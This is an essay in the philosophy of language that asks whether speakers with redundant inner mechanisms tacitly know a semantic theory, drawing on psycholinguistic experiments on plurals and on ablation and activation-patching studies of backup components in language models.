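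The proportionality demand rules out counting the whole list as one state only if we apply it to each output separately. If the effect is the whole pattern of ten correct responses, the list is exactly proportional to it, since the speaker would lose part of the pattern if any entry were missing. The demand must therefore be for one state that is proportional to each of the ten outputs individually. This fits Evans's idea that a state should help to explain how a speaker reacts to each of ten sentences.

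Strandin admits a weakness in treating facts as causes. "L1 works" is logically equivalent to "L1 works, or L1 works and so do L2 to L10". If the first statement gives the cause, so does the second, and any other sentence could be added in the same way. Strandin can only suggest that we prefer the shorter of two equivalent statements. The weakness seems harmless for tacit knowledge. Even if we mention the rest of the list when we explain the responses to "Fa" and "Ga", we still state two different facts, one about L1 and one about L2.

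Spare mechanisms are a more serious problem when their scope differs from that of the main one. Imagine a single-state speaker who also memorizes all ten sentences with "a", as people do with phrases they hear often. She still uses S every time. If S failed, she would still respond correctly to "Fa" from memory, so the proportional cause of that response is that S or L1 works. For "Ga" it is that S or L2 works. She now has ten proportional causes instead of one, so a criterion that requires a single proportional cause implies that she lost the rule by memorizing the sentences.

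The speaker who relies on her ten list entries and has M2 in reserve also fails the test, because each of her responses depends on whether M2 or the relevant entry works. That seems right, since M2 has never done anything. But she fails for the same reason as the speaker who memorizes phrases. The result depends only on which mechanisms are in working order, so the test doesn't distinguish the mechanisms that produced the responses from those that didn't.

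One could follow Strandin's treatment of preemption and look for a more specific effect for which only one mechanism was needed. S was needed for the response it produced, with its particular timing, and the same would have been true for all ten sentences. The speaker who memorizes phrases then counts as knowing the rule again. But the race speaker fails again, because M1 and M2 were each needed for different responses when the effect is this specific. We could choose the more general effect for her and the more specific one for the other speaker, but then we would be choosing effects to fit our opinion about who knows the rule, which the criterion was supposed to guide.

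### Where the common cause has to lie

We may not need to combine M1 and M2, because they may share an earlier cause. Suppose a state U registers that the speaker has heard "a" and starts both mechanisms. All ten responses depend on U, and nothing else in her could replace it. U is not a collection, and it serves the right ten sentences. If U counts, the simultaneous and race speakers meet even the demand for exactly one common cause.

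Unfortunately, a list speaker can also have U. Suppose she recognizes sentences by their letters, with one detector for each name and one for each predicate, and the entry for "Fa" becomes active when the detectors for "F" and "a" both respond. She has twenty detectors, two of them act in each response, and each acts in ten responses. This again matches Evans's count, although she uses the letters only to find the sentence's entry in her list.

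This case is harder for Davies than the nutrients were. The nutrient supplies did not respond to information in the system, but the detectors respond to information about which letters the sentence contains. They have no information about John or baldness, however. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* reports Wright's complaint that a causal structure that mirrors a theory may show sensitivity only to the syntax of expressions, not to their meaning. The complaint is right about the detectors. If the criterion is to exclude them, the common cause must not only respond to "a" but also take the speaker from "a" to John, as Davies's talk of a mechanism's role implies.

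A common cause can also come too late in the process to link a name to its bearer. M1 and M2 might both put their answer in the same slot, which holds whoever the sentence is about. John's being in the slot causes all ten responses, and this is information of the right sort. But the slot would hold John in the same way if he had a second name, so it cannot be what links him to "a" in particular. That link is made between registering the name and identifying the person, and this speaker has two mechanisms at that stage.

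It can be hard to say where that stage begins. The link need not lie in U just because changing U alone could turn all ten responses into responses about Harry. A fault that made U treat "a" as "b" would do this too, since "b" denotes Harry, but it would only mean that the speaker had misheard. Her other abilities would reveal the mistake, because she would say "b" when asked to repeat the sentence. If she repeated "a" correctly and still took the sentence to be about Harry, the fault would lie in her understanding of the name. So to find the stage at which a common cause counts, we have to look beyond her judgements about when sentences are true.

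### A speaker with two theories

So far M1 and M2 have held the same link, and they could be two copies of one procedure. Suppose instead that a speaker has two different procedures for the whole language. One mirrors the twenty-axiom theory. It has a state for each name and a state for each predicate, and each predicate state does its own combining. The other mirrors the twenty-one-axiom theory and has one component that does the combining for every sentence. Both run whenever she hears a sentence, and they always give the same result.

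A speaker with two mechanisms need not be purely fanciful. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the knowledge a child might use in learning a language to the training wheels on a bicycle, which the rider later takes off. But a speaker who learned by one procedure and then developed a quicker one might keep both.

Both theories contain the axiom that "a" denotes John, so for names she is a simultaneous speaker, and everything said above about M1 and M2 applies to her. Her two procedures differ only in how they handle predicates and combine them with names.

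The two procedures could be treated as realizations of one state here as well, but only without the requirement of separate elements. The second procedure's state for "F" and its combining component together do exactly what the first procedure's state for "F" does by itself, so the pair could be called a second realization of the twenty-axiom theory's axiom for "F". But a speaker who had only the second procedure would have such a pair for each of the ten predicates, and so would also know the twenty-axiom theory. The distinction that Davies defended, between speakers who match one theory and speakers who match the other, would then disappear, as would the distinction between a rule and a list. The requirement of separate elements prevents this because all ten pairs contain the same combining component.

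If we keep the procedures apart and count each of two simultaneous mechanisms as a cause, the demand for at least one common cause implies that this speaker tacitly knows both theories. Each axiom of each theory has a state that helps to produce all the responses it should. Similarly, a person who multiplies both by long multiplication and by splitting the numbers into easier factors knows two methods, and nobody thinks that we must choose which one she really knows. One could instead credit the speaker with a single theory of thirty-one axioms: ten for names, two sets of ten for predicates, and the general one. This theory would give two derivations for each sentence, both using the axiom for "a". But the speaker has separate states for "a" in the two procedures, so the mirror constraint would hold only if these counted as one state, an assumption we avoid by crediting her with two theories.

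Quine's challenge and the later debate about axioms both concern which of several equivalent theories is right for a speaker. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes the responses of Evans, Davies and Miller as attempts to narrow down the candidates, on the assumption that we can credit a speaker with one only if we can eliminate the others. For this speaker we can rule out the list theory but neither of the other two, and further evidence would not help because both are true of her.

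Suppose a boy had attended both of Quine's Danish schools and divided "ABC" one way by one grammar and the other way by the other. If a linguist asked which division was the real one, there would be no single answer, much as Quine suspected. But the reason would be different from Quine's, because the boy's inner states would make both divisions real. Another boy who accepted the same sentences might use only one of them.

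## Evidence from speakers: learning, loss, revision and response times

Two people who accept the same sentences may still differ in how they learned them and in what they would lose after a stroke. Wright reports that Evans thought a satisfactory account of the neurophysiology would settle which theory a speaker tacitly knows, but that two observations would be strong evidence in the meantime. The first is that speakers who have heard a name and a predicate only in other sentences can understand a sentence that combines them. The second is that speakers who lose their understanding of one sentence through forgetting, disease or damage tend to lose it for all the others that share its name or its predicate. Davies added a third kind of evidence, from how speakers revise what they know. A second mechanism affects each of these tests differently.

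### Learning new sentences

Suppose each of the six speakers understands the ten predicates but has never heard the name "a". She then hears "Fa" in circumstances that make it clear the sentence is about John. In the single-state speaker, S now links "a" to John, so she understands the other nine sentences at once. The divided speaker understands only "Fa" and the other four sentences in D1's half, and the list speaker understands only "Fa". If the ten sentences come up in random order without repeats, the single-state speaker understands them all after hearing one, the divided speaker after hearing 2.67 on average, and the list speaker after hearing all ten.

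The speakers with M1 and M2 do as well as the single-state speaker even if only one of their mechanisms changes in response to "Fa", because that mechanism can handle the other nine sentences by itself. This test cannot detect a second mechanism, but having one doesn't count against a speaker.

Wright argues that, on Evans's account, a theorist needs data about which new sentences learners can understand, and about patterns in how speakers lose understanding, before she can even guess which categories of word the speaker's dispositions correspond to. Philosophers have not collected such data. They have used roughly the categories that Gottlob Frege invented in the nineteenth century and relied on intuitions about what particular sentences mean. Wright takes this as a sign that Evans misdescribed their project, though he allows that they might simply not have noticed what it required.

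### Losing sentences together

Suppose the speakers know all ten sentences, and a disease destroys each mechanism for "a" independently with probability 0.1 but does not affect the states for predicates.

| Speaker | Loses nothing | Loses some of the ten | Loses all ten | Average number lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-state | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Simultaneous, backup or race | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
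| Divided | 0.81 | 0.18 (always five) | 0.01 | 1 |
| List | 0.35 | 0.65 (most often one) | 1 in 10 billion | 1 |

The single-state, divided and list speakers all lose one sentence on average, so an average score would not distinguish them, but the pattern of their losses would. A list speaker who has lost "Fa" still has only a 0.1 chance of having lost "Ga", whereas a single-state speaker who has lost "Fa" has certainly lost "Ga" too. The speakers with M1 and M2 lose "a" a tenth as often as the single-state speaker does, but when they lose it they too lose all ten sentences, so by Evans's second test they know a rule.

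One patient who has lost all ten sentences isn't enough to show this. The divided speaker also loses all ten with probability 0.01, so such a patient is no better evidence for M1 and M2 than for D1 and D2. Among a thousand patients of each type, about ten in each group will have lost all ten sentences, but about 180 of the divided speakers will have lost exactly five, and none of the speakers with M1 and M2 will have done so.

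If a surgeon removes M1 from the simultaneous speaker, she does no worse than if the surgeon had removed tissue unrelated to language. A targeted lesion is a physical version of the but-for test, so a lesion that changes nothing does not show that the removed part was idle.

Removing M1 and M2 together would reveal what they do, but the surgeon has to know which two parts to remove. Among twenty candidates there are 190 pairs, and if a speaker might have three mechanisms there are 1,140 triples to try as well. (Researchers who ablate parts of trained networks face the same arithmetic, though they can at least repair the damage.)

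Response times can sometimes distinguish a mechanism that was producing responses from one held in reserve. On the sentence that M1 handles in 300 milliseconds and M2 in 340, the race speaker still answers correctly without M1 but takes 40 milliseconds longer. The backup speaker probably also becomes slower without M1, because M2 has to start after M1 fails. Losing M2 slows the race speaker on the four sentences where M2 used to finish first, but it doesn't affect the backup speaker. Response times are less useful for the simultaneous speaker, who might respond just as quickly with either mechanism alone.

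### When a shared supply fails

These calculations assume that damage to one mechanism is independent of damage to the others. But a stroke destroys whatever lies in one region of the brain. If L1 to L10 lay side by side, one stroke could remove all ten, and the list speaker would seem to have lost a rule.

Davies's nutrient example makes this accident systematic, because each row and each column in his speaker's grid of stored results has its own nutrient supply. If the supply to the row for "a" fails with probability 0.1 and nothing else goes wrong, she loses all ten sentences with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses none, just as the single-state speaker does. No amount of data about loss would distinguish the two speakers. Joint loss is evidence that the ten abilities depend on something in common, but that could be a supply that sustains ten separate entries.

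Learning would separate them, at least in Davies's version, because his speaker has to acquire her hundred entries. But one can change the example so that she passes this test too. Suppose she has had the complete grid since birth, and hearing a word for the first time turns on the supply for its row or column. Once she has heard "Fa" and "Gb", the supplies for two rows and two columns are on, so she also understands "Ga" and "Fb", which she has never heard. Nobody's memory works like this, but the example shows that a speaker could pass both of Evans's tests and still have only a list.

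Davies's third test is meant to close this gap. Suppose that the name "a" passes from John to Harry, and a speaker learns this from hearing "Fa" used in the new way. If she is the single-state speaker, S changes, and she now takes all ten sentences to be about Harry. The speaker with the grid can correct her entry for "Fa", but her other nine entries are still about John, because the supply to the row does not affect whom the entries are about.

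*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* raises the question of whether a nutrient story can work for revision as well. Such a story could give the speaker a row for every pairing of a name with a person. Ten names and ten people make a hundred rows and, with ten predicates, a thousand entries. When she learns that "a" now stands for Harry, the supply to the row for "a" and John shuts off, and the supply to the row for "a" and Harry turns on. All ten sentences change together. But which supply is running now depends on whom she takes the name to stand for, and it determines whether she understands the ten sentences to be about John or about Harry. It is therefore no longer obvious that she lacks a state for "'a' denotes Harry", since she seems to have one that is stored inefficiently. The doubt in the essay is less damaging than it looks, because the changes that let the example pass the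 test also make it a worse counterexample.

Davies also used revision to separate the twenty-axiom theory from the twenty-one-axiom theory. Patterns of learning and loss help less here, since both theories have one axiom for each name and one for each predicate. Suppose that speakers start to use sentences about the past, with no change in the words, so that "Fa" now means that John used to be bald and "Ga" that he used to be happy, and that a learner hears the new usage only with "F" and "G". If she matches the twenty-one-axiom theory, she can revise the one state that combines names with predicates, and all hundred sentences shift to the past. If she matches the twenty-axiom theory, she has to change her states for "F" and "G" separately, and she still understands sentences with the other eight predicates as being about the present until she hears them used in the new way. The first learner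 could instead decide that "F" and "G" had each changed their meaning, so the wider shift isn't guaranteed, but only she has a single state whose revision would extend it to the other predicates.

### When only one mechanism learns

Revision is the most revealing of the three tests for speakers with M1 and M2, because it can make the two mechanisms conflict. Suppose that "a" now names Harry, and that M1 is updated but M2 still links "a" to John. For comparison, suppose that only D1 is updated in the divided speaker, and only L1 in the list speaker.

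| Speaker | Whom the ten sentences are about | After she loses the mechanism that learned |
|---|---|---|
| Single-state | Harry in all ten | She understands none |
| Backup | Harry in all ten | John in all ten |
| Simultaneous | Harry by M1 and John by M2, in all ten | John in all ten |
| Race | Harry in 1, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 10; John in the rest | John in all ten |
| Divided | Harry in 1 to 5; John in 6 to 10 | Nothing in 1 to 5; John in 6 to 10 |
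| List | Harry in 1; John in the rest | Nothing in 1; John in the rest |

If only M1 learned the new understanding of "a", nobody could tell the backup speaker from a single-state speaker until M1 failed. She would then go back to the understanding that everyone else had given up. If only M2 learned it, she would seem to have learned nothing.

What the simultaneous speaker says when M1 and M2 conflict depends on how she handles the conflict, which the description of her leaves open. She might follow M1, in which case she too seems to revise perfectly. She might hesitate and make no judgement. Or she might follow M1 on some occasions and M2 on others, and contradict herself from one day to the next. While M1 and M2 agreed, no one could have told from her speech which of these she would do.

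The race speaker takes six sentences to be about Harry and four to be about John, a pattern that makes no sense as a view about the name. If slight tiredness changes which races M2 wins, the pattern changes too. She looks like a divided speaker on the revision test, but she looked like a speaker with one state on the loss test. These results are compatible, as the last column of the table shows. When she loses M1, M2 takes over all ten sentences, but when the divided speaker loses D1, no other mechanism can take over its five. So uneven revision is evidence of separate stores, but it doesn't show that each store serves only some of the sentences.

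If each mechanism picks up the change with probability 0.9, independently of the other, both do so with probability 0.81, exactly one with probability 0.18, and neither with probability 0.01. A single-state speaker misses the change more often, with probability 0.1, but she treats all ten sentences the same way. A spare mechanism thus makes a speaker less likely to lose a word but more likely to be inconsistent about it.

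The best reason for counting M1 and M2 as one state was that we could predict all ten outputs from knowing that at least one of them works, without knowing which. We can't do that after an uneven revision, because with M1 alone the sentences would be about Harry, and with M2 alone they would be about John. If some earlier state always updates the two mechanisms together, uneven revisions never happen, and it's reasonable to treat M1 and M2 as one state realized twice. If they learn separately, they have agreed so far only because they had the same lessons.

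### Two routes to a regular plural

Real speakers seem to have more than one way of processing some words, and psychologists have studied this most closely in plural nouns. Many Dutch nouns form the plural by adding "-en", so that "wolk" (cloud) becomes "wolken". The ending is productive, meaning that speakers also add it to new nouns. A reader could therefore recognize "wolken" either by parsing it into "wolk" and "-en" or by retrieving the whole word from memory. Theories have ranged from those on which readers store every such form to those on which they parse them all.

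Word frequency helps to distinguish these possibilities. If readers always parsed regular plurals, how often they had met a particular plural should make no difference, as long as its parts were familiar. So researchers compare nouns that are more common in the singular, such as "nose", with nouns that are more common in the plural, such as "eye". In a typical experiment, readers see a string of letters and press a button to say whether it is a word.

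Baayen, Dijkstra and Schreuder (1997), in *Singulars and Plurals in Dutch*, reported two experiments with the ending "-en". When the singular was more common than the plural, readers recognized it faster. When the plural was more common, there was no such difference. This suggests that readers have stored the common plurals, even though these are regular and readers could have worked them out. To explain the response times, Baayen and colleagues proposed a mathematical model of what is in effect a race speaker, in which looking up and parsing start together and the faster one determines the response.

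Other researchers have found the same contrast between the two kinds of noun in Italian, French and English, and signs that readers store regular verb forms in Dutch and English. *Dual-Route Model* (Müller, ten Bosch and Ernestus 2021), a set of slides on spoken words, summarizes the earlier work on reading. Models in which readers look up every word are especially good at explaining why people read common words faster, while models with two routes can also explain the evidence that readers break words into parts.

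The balance between the routes isn't fixed. In *Inflectional complexity and experience affect plural processing in younger and older readers*, Reifegerste, Meyer and Zwitserlood (2017) compared readers of Dutch and German and found that both the complexity of a language's endings and the reader's experience made a difference. It is unclear whether the same account holds for speaking. If speakers always built regular plurals from their parts, how common a plural was should have no effect of its own, but studies of Dutch and English have given contrasting results. In *The production of singular- and plural- dominant nouns in Dutch*, Beyersmann, Dutton and colleagues asked people to name pictures aloud. For nouns whose singular was more common, people produced singulars faster and more accurately than plurals, which at least fits the reading experiments.

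This evidence for two routes is indirect. Researchers infer a race between lookup and parsing from how well a model that contains one fits the averages, and other models may fit too. For example, a reader who tried looking the word up first and parsed it only if that failed would also be slow with rare plurals, and she would be a version of the backup speaker. Baayen himself has since used a different kind of model. A University of Tübingen list of his publications includes two papers from 2023 that apply "discriminative learning" to word recognition and to plurals in Maltese. Such models have many learned connections between forms and meanings instead of the separate entries and rules of the older models. If one of them turned out to be right, counting a reader's routes might not make sense.

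If the two-route model is right, though, it creates a difficulty for one reading of Evans. The two routes differ from M1 and M2 because the parsing route can handle every regular plural, while each stored form handles just one. The Dutch reader therefore resembles the single-state speaker who also memorizes common sentences, except that her stored forms often produce the response. Suppose that parsing produces her response to most plurals, while her stored form of "wolken" produces her response to that word. Then no single state causes all her responses to regular plurals. If Evans's demand concerned particular responses, she would gradually lose the rule for "-en" as she read more and stored more plurals.

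That can't be right, since she can still read the plural of a noun she has never seen. If she forgot "wolken" as a whole word, she would recognize it from its parts. If the demand is for a standing capacity, she meets it, because the parsing route can handle every regular plural and does handle many. Her case is also more than a philosopher's invention, so it supports that reading better than the race speaker did.

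### How fast a race can be

Both the plural model and the race speaker assume that two processes run side by side without helping each other. Experimenters can sometimes test this assumption with response times. They ask people to press a button as soon as they see a light or hear a tone. People respond faster when the light and the tone come together, but a race would produce some of this gain by chance, even if the two signals never combined. If each process takes either 300 or 400 milliseconds, with equal probability and independently of the other, each averages 350 alone. When both run, at least one takes 300 milliseconds three times in four, so the faster of the two averages 325.

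In 1982 the psychologist Jeff Miller (not the philosopher who defended the mirror constraint) proposed a limit on how much a race can gain. For any time *t*,

P(response by *t*, both signals) ≤ P(response by *t*, light alone) + P(response by *t*, tone alone).

In a race, a response has occurred by time *t* only if the light's process or the tone's process has finished by then. The probability that at least one of two events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate probabilities. The inequality therefore holds whether the two processes are independent or tend to be fast and slow together, but it assumes that each runs at the same speed alongside the other as it does alone.

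Suppose people respond within 300 milliseconds on 20% of trials with the light alone and on 15% with the tone alone. In a race between the two processes, people would respond that quickly on at most 35% of trials with both signals, and on 32% if the processes are independent. A race could not produce a rate of 45% if each process runs at the same speed as it does alone.

A violation like this leaves two main explanations. The signals may feed into a common stage that reaches its threshold sooner when it receives both, or the processes may still race but speed each other up. If the signals pool, both help to produce the same response, as when M1 and M2 together make the state for "F" fire more vigorously, so there is a good case for counting each as a cause. If the processes race, only one of them produces each response. The other affects when the response comes, which is enough for influence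 in Lewis's sense.

Finding no violation shows less. The inequality cannot be violated at late times, because once people respond by *t* on 70% of trials with one signal and 60% with the other, the sum is above 100%. Many arrangements other than a race also satisfy it at every time. A speaker who always uses M1 when both mechanisms are available, and keeps M2 idle, responds as fast with two mechanisms as she does with M1 alone, so she can never exceed the sum. A simultaneous speaker whose mechanisms always take exactly the same time and do not pool their signals can never exceed it either, so the inequality does not distinguish either speaker from the race speaker.

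The test is also harder to apply to words than to lights and tones, because it requires trials on which only one process runs. A plural that is new to the reader isolates parsing, but she can also parse any regular plural she has stored, so no word isolates lookup. An experimenter would have to switch off parsing for a few trials and then switch it back on. Nobody can do this to a reader, but it is fairly easy in an artificial neural network.

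## Experiments that disable or replace parts of language models

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Researchers can pause one partway through a sentence, read the activity of any part, change it, and let the model continue. Most current models are transformers, which process text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier words to later ones, and a block of simple units called neurons. If such a model had two mechanisms for one rule, we could switch off either or both while it processed the same sentence, then switch them back on.

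### Disabling and replacing, step by step

A good language model gives "is" a higher score than "are" after "The manager", and a lower score than "are" after "The managers". Suppose the margin, which is the score for "is" minus the score for "are", is 3 after "The manager" and −3 after "The managers". We want to know whether a certain attention head helps carry the subject's grammatical number to the verb.

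Disabling a component to see what changes is called ablation:

1. Run the model on "The manager" and record the margin, 3.
2. Run it again, but set the head's output to zero, or to its average over many other texts.
3. Compare the margins. If the new one is 1, the head was responsible for two of the three points.

Activation patching replaces the head's output with its output on another sentence. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, explains it with this pair:

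1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the head's output.
2. Run it on "The manager", but overwrite the head's output with the saved one. Later layers now work with the replacement.
3. Compare the margins. If the new one is −1, the model prefers "are", although it has read a singular subject.

Ablation removes everything the head was doing, whereas patching changes only what differs between the two sentences, so they can give very different results. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model ten two-option questions about capital cities. Setting twelve selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while doing the same to twelve random neurons made almost no difference. But giving the selected neurons their activity from other capital questions also changed almost nothing, because that activity hardly varied from question to question.

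These neurons are the closest thing to Davies's nutrient supplies found so far in a real system. They help cause all ten answers, and one of them was the most influential neuron for every question, yet there is no sign that they carry information about any particular city. A researcher who had only ablated them could easily have mistaken them for the common cause that Evans wanted.

### Two components, either of which is enough

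Suppose that components A and B each become active after a singular subject, and that a later component, C, produces "is" if A or B is active and "are" otherwise.

| Run | A | B | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The manager", unchanged | Active | Active | is |
| "The manager", A disabled | Silent | Active | is |
| "The manager", B disabled | Active | Silent | is |
| "The manager", both disabled | Silent | Silent | are |
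| "The managers", unchanged | Silent | Silent | are |
| "The managers", A's activity inserted | Active | Silent | is |
| "The managers", B's activity inserted | Silent | Active | is |

If either A or B is enough for C, disabling one component at a time will reveal neither. Disabling both together shows that they matter, and so does inserting the activity of either one into the run on the other sentence. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda 2024) calls disabling "noising" and inserting "denoising". Noising shows whether the model needs a component's activity to keep its answer, and denoising shows whether that activity is enough to restore the answer. If C needed both A and B, disabling either would change the verb, while inserting only one would have no effect.

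C acts as an "or" only for singular subjects. For plural subjects it acts as an "and", because "are" requires both A and B to be silent, so a single wrong signal produces "The managers is". The network therefore has a backup only for singular subjects. In a network with two complete agreement mechanisms, each would represent both singular and plural. Inserting a singular signal into one of them when the subject is plural would make the two conflict, as M1 and M2 did when only one of them learned that "a" now names Harry. The result would depend on how the network resolved the conflict.

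We can avoid such conflicts by inserting activity into a run in which both mechanisms are inactive, for example because the speaker has heard a cough in place of "a". The table shows how each speaker from earlier sections would respond to one sentence if we could do this to her.

| Speaker | Disable one mechanism | Disable both | Insert the activity of M1 (or D1) | Insert the activity of M2 (or D2) |
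|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | No change | Response lost | Response restored | Response restored |
| Backup | No change | Response lost | Response restored | No change |
| Divided, on one of D1's sentences | Response lost if it is D1 | Response lost | Response restored | No change |

Inserting activity distinguishes the simultaneous speaker from the backup speaker, which disabling cannot do. In the backup speaker, M2 is idle during the run we copy from, so there is no activity to insert. The table omits the race speaker because a standard transformer runs every layer for every word, so no component wins by finishing early.

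### What interpretability inherits from Lewis

Mueller argues that researchers who intervene on networks have adopted Lewis's counterfactual theory along with its problems. Suppose either of two neurons can bring a third close to its maximum activation. When both are active, removing just one has little effect on the third, so a search that keeps only components with large effects will discard both. Mueller expects this to happen often, since a layer contains many neurons and some are likely to have similar functions.

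Preemption causes a different error. Mueller says that ablation will find the component that produces the behavior but will miss its backup until the first component has been removed. That is true only if the backup is imperfect, because a perfect backup would compensate fully for the loss and the experimenter would miss both components.

Mueller also objects to inferring a long-range effect from a chain of short ones. In an example he credits to Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on his ducking, and his ducking depends on the boulder, but he would also have survived without the boulder. Lewis's remedy for preemption relied on such chains. In a network, showing that one head affects another and that the second affects the verb does not establish that the first affects the verb. Mueller thinks the first usually won't affect the verb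 unless all the information passes through a bottleneck on the way.

He nevertheless recommends keeping the counterfactual theory, since regularity theories have trouble telling causes from correlations and it is easy to intervene on a network. He proposes that researchers should:

- activate inactive components as well as disable active ones;
- search over sets of components where they can;
- test on varied data, because two components may coincide on a narrow set of sentences and come apart elsewhere;
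- build small networks with known overdetermination and preemption, on which to try out their methods.

The advice about data applies to M1 and M2, since two mechanisms that agree on ten sentences might disagree on an eleventh.

Near the end of the paper, Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thinks that when several components promote the same output, their effects usually add up, so each makes a measurable difference. But whether components with additive effects are redundant depends on which effect we measure. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) reports experiments on models that answer questions about images. In one model, Qwen-VL 7B, disabling a group of 21 heads changed some of the answers. For 85.5% of these, disabling any one head alone would not have changed the answer, but disabling single heads did lower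 the margin, by between 0.2 and 1.7 points.

The heads are like the voters in the election won by 11 votes to 0. By the but-for test, no head caused the answer, but each head caused the size of the margin. Redundancy also varies between models that do the same task. In PaliGemma 3B, the corresponding figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

### Heads that take over

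The best-studied case of apparent preemption comes from GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 144 attention heads. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". In 2023 Kevin Wang and colleagues described the set of components that together produce this behavior, called a circuit. It includes three heads called name movers, which help write the correct name, and backup heads, which compensate when the name movers are disabled.

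Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how well this works. In the intact model, the margin between the right name and the wrong one is 2.57. Removing the three name movers reduces it by only 11%, to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads rises from 0.57 to 1.68. Disabling the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times the total damage of disabling each group separately. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers but held the backups at their usual output, the margin fell by about another 0.57, so the repair depends on the backups changing what they do.

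This resembles the backup speaker, but her M2 is idle until M1 fails, whereas the backup heads contribute 0.57 in the intact model. Their contribution also grows gradually as the experimenter removes one, two and then three name movers. On the 2015 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, M1 was the only cause in the backup speaker because M2 did not fire, and we cannot say the same of the name movers. The model is more like a simultaneous speaker with one strong mechanism and one weak one, which contributes more when the strong one is missing. The task also doesn't quite test a rule of grammar, since "John gave a drink to John" is odd but grammatical.

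Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component if one measures only the intact model. The surgeon in the last section faced the same difficulty when she had to test pairs of regions. But a researcher who already knows the main mechanism can avoid testing every pair by removing that mechanism and checking how much more each remaining component matters than before. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this procedure scored 0.94 at picking out the eight backups from the other 141 heads, whereas the best method that used only the intact model scored 0.67. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups, so the backups respond specifically to the loss of the name movers.

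In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues found that when a layer of the model Chinchilla 7B is disabled, later layers compensate. They called this the Hydra effect. Heimersheim and Nanda report that the later layers made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. If a layer had added ten points to the score of the right answer, later layers would restore about seven, and the experimenter would still see a drop of about three. This case is less like the backup speaker, because a layer contains many heads and neurons that do different things. The result does not show that any single later part could have done the disabled layer's job, as M2 can do M1's.

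### A backup or a released brake

A model can also recover without anything like M2. Transformers rescale the total signal before the output, so when one contribution disappears, the others may count for more. Some components normally push against the model's answer, and they push less when the signal they oppose weakens. In 2024 Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda attributed part of such self-repair to rescaling and part to neurons that stop erasing some of the signal. Rescaling cannot explain all of the self-repair in GPT-2 small, because the backup heads kept about 80% of their extra effect when Gong and colleagues held rescaling fixed.

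Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the components that seem to step in are usually doing what they always do. They had four models judge whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of simply deleting this core, they varied the strength of its signal, λ. At λ = 1 the core behaves normally, at 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at −1 it behaves as if the statement were of the opposite kind. Within this range, the contribution of a later component to the right verdict was roughly a straight line:

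contribution = own + γλ.

Suppose "own" is 1 and γ is −3. In the intact model the component contributes 1 − 3 = −2, so it works against the right verdict. Without the core's signal it contributes 1 and supports the verdict. Someone who compared only these two conditions would report that a backup had switched on, though the component's wiring had not changed. A real switch's contribution would stay flat until the signal fell below some level and then jump.

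Of the 81 components the core could reach, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. In the GPT-2 circuit for names, seven of the ten heads the experiment could reach followed such a line, all with negative slopes. This agrees with the gradual response that Gong and colleagues measured, although they call the backups dormant. The paper's title is broader than its evidence. Apart from the names circuit, the evidence comes from one true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues had selected components whose outputs were related to truth and falsity.

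At λ = 0 the core carries no information about whether the statement is true, so a component that still supports the right verdict must get that information from another source. If there is an M2, we should look for it in that source, not in the slope.

Both processes can occur in one model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. The backup response grew, while the strength of heads that normally suppress copying fell towards zero. When the researchers blocked only the direct signal from the retrieval heads to certain later heads, the suppressing heads relaxed but the backup heads hardly responded. The suppressing heads therefore seem to act like a released brake, but the backup heads respond to something more than the loss of that signal.

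### "Or" gates and rival circuits

Since Mueller's paper, researchers have looked for redundancy more systematically. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, searched GPT-2 small by both noising and denoising. They assigned connections found only by noising to "and" gates, those found only by denoising to "or" gates, and those found by both to "adder" gates, where the effects add up. As expected, removing one connection from an "or" gate had little effect.

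In the circuit for names, "or" gates almost always joined heads with the same function, whereas "and" gates typically joined heads with different functions, roughly as one would expect if some heads duplicate others. This result is also the closest anyone has come to answering Mueller's caveat, because a connection that denoising finds was already carrying something useful in the intact model. But adder gates contributed far more to the output than either other kind, which supports his view that effects usually add up. The proportion of "or" gates depended on the search method, so these experiments do not show that a fixed share of the model is redundant.

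*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites a 2024 study of a larger model, Llama-2 7B, which found interchangeable pathways that write the answer at the same time when the model reasons step by step. This is some evidence of overdetermination, but the pathways overdetermine the answer only if each would be sufficient without the others.

Yavuz also gave three small models questions that take two steps, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Replacing the activity of twelve neurons with their activity on the one-step question usually made the model answer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve. Among the questions whose answer changed when the activity of all twelve was replaced, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third. The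 original answer may have needed both subsets in these cases, although the result seems to show redundancy.

These subsets are alternative ways of losing the answer "Scar", not of producing it. If disturbing either of two groups loses the answer, the model needed both groups undisturbed, just as C needed both A and B to be silent to produce "are". Simple addition also explains much of the result. If the margin is 3 and each of six neurons can reduce it by 1, any three can bring it to zero, so there are many ways to pick two separate groups of three. This fits Yavuz's observation that alternatives were more common when the model was less confident. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin.

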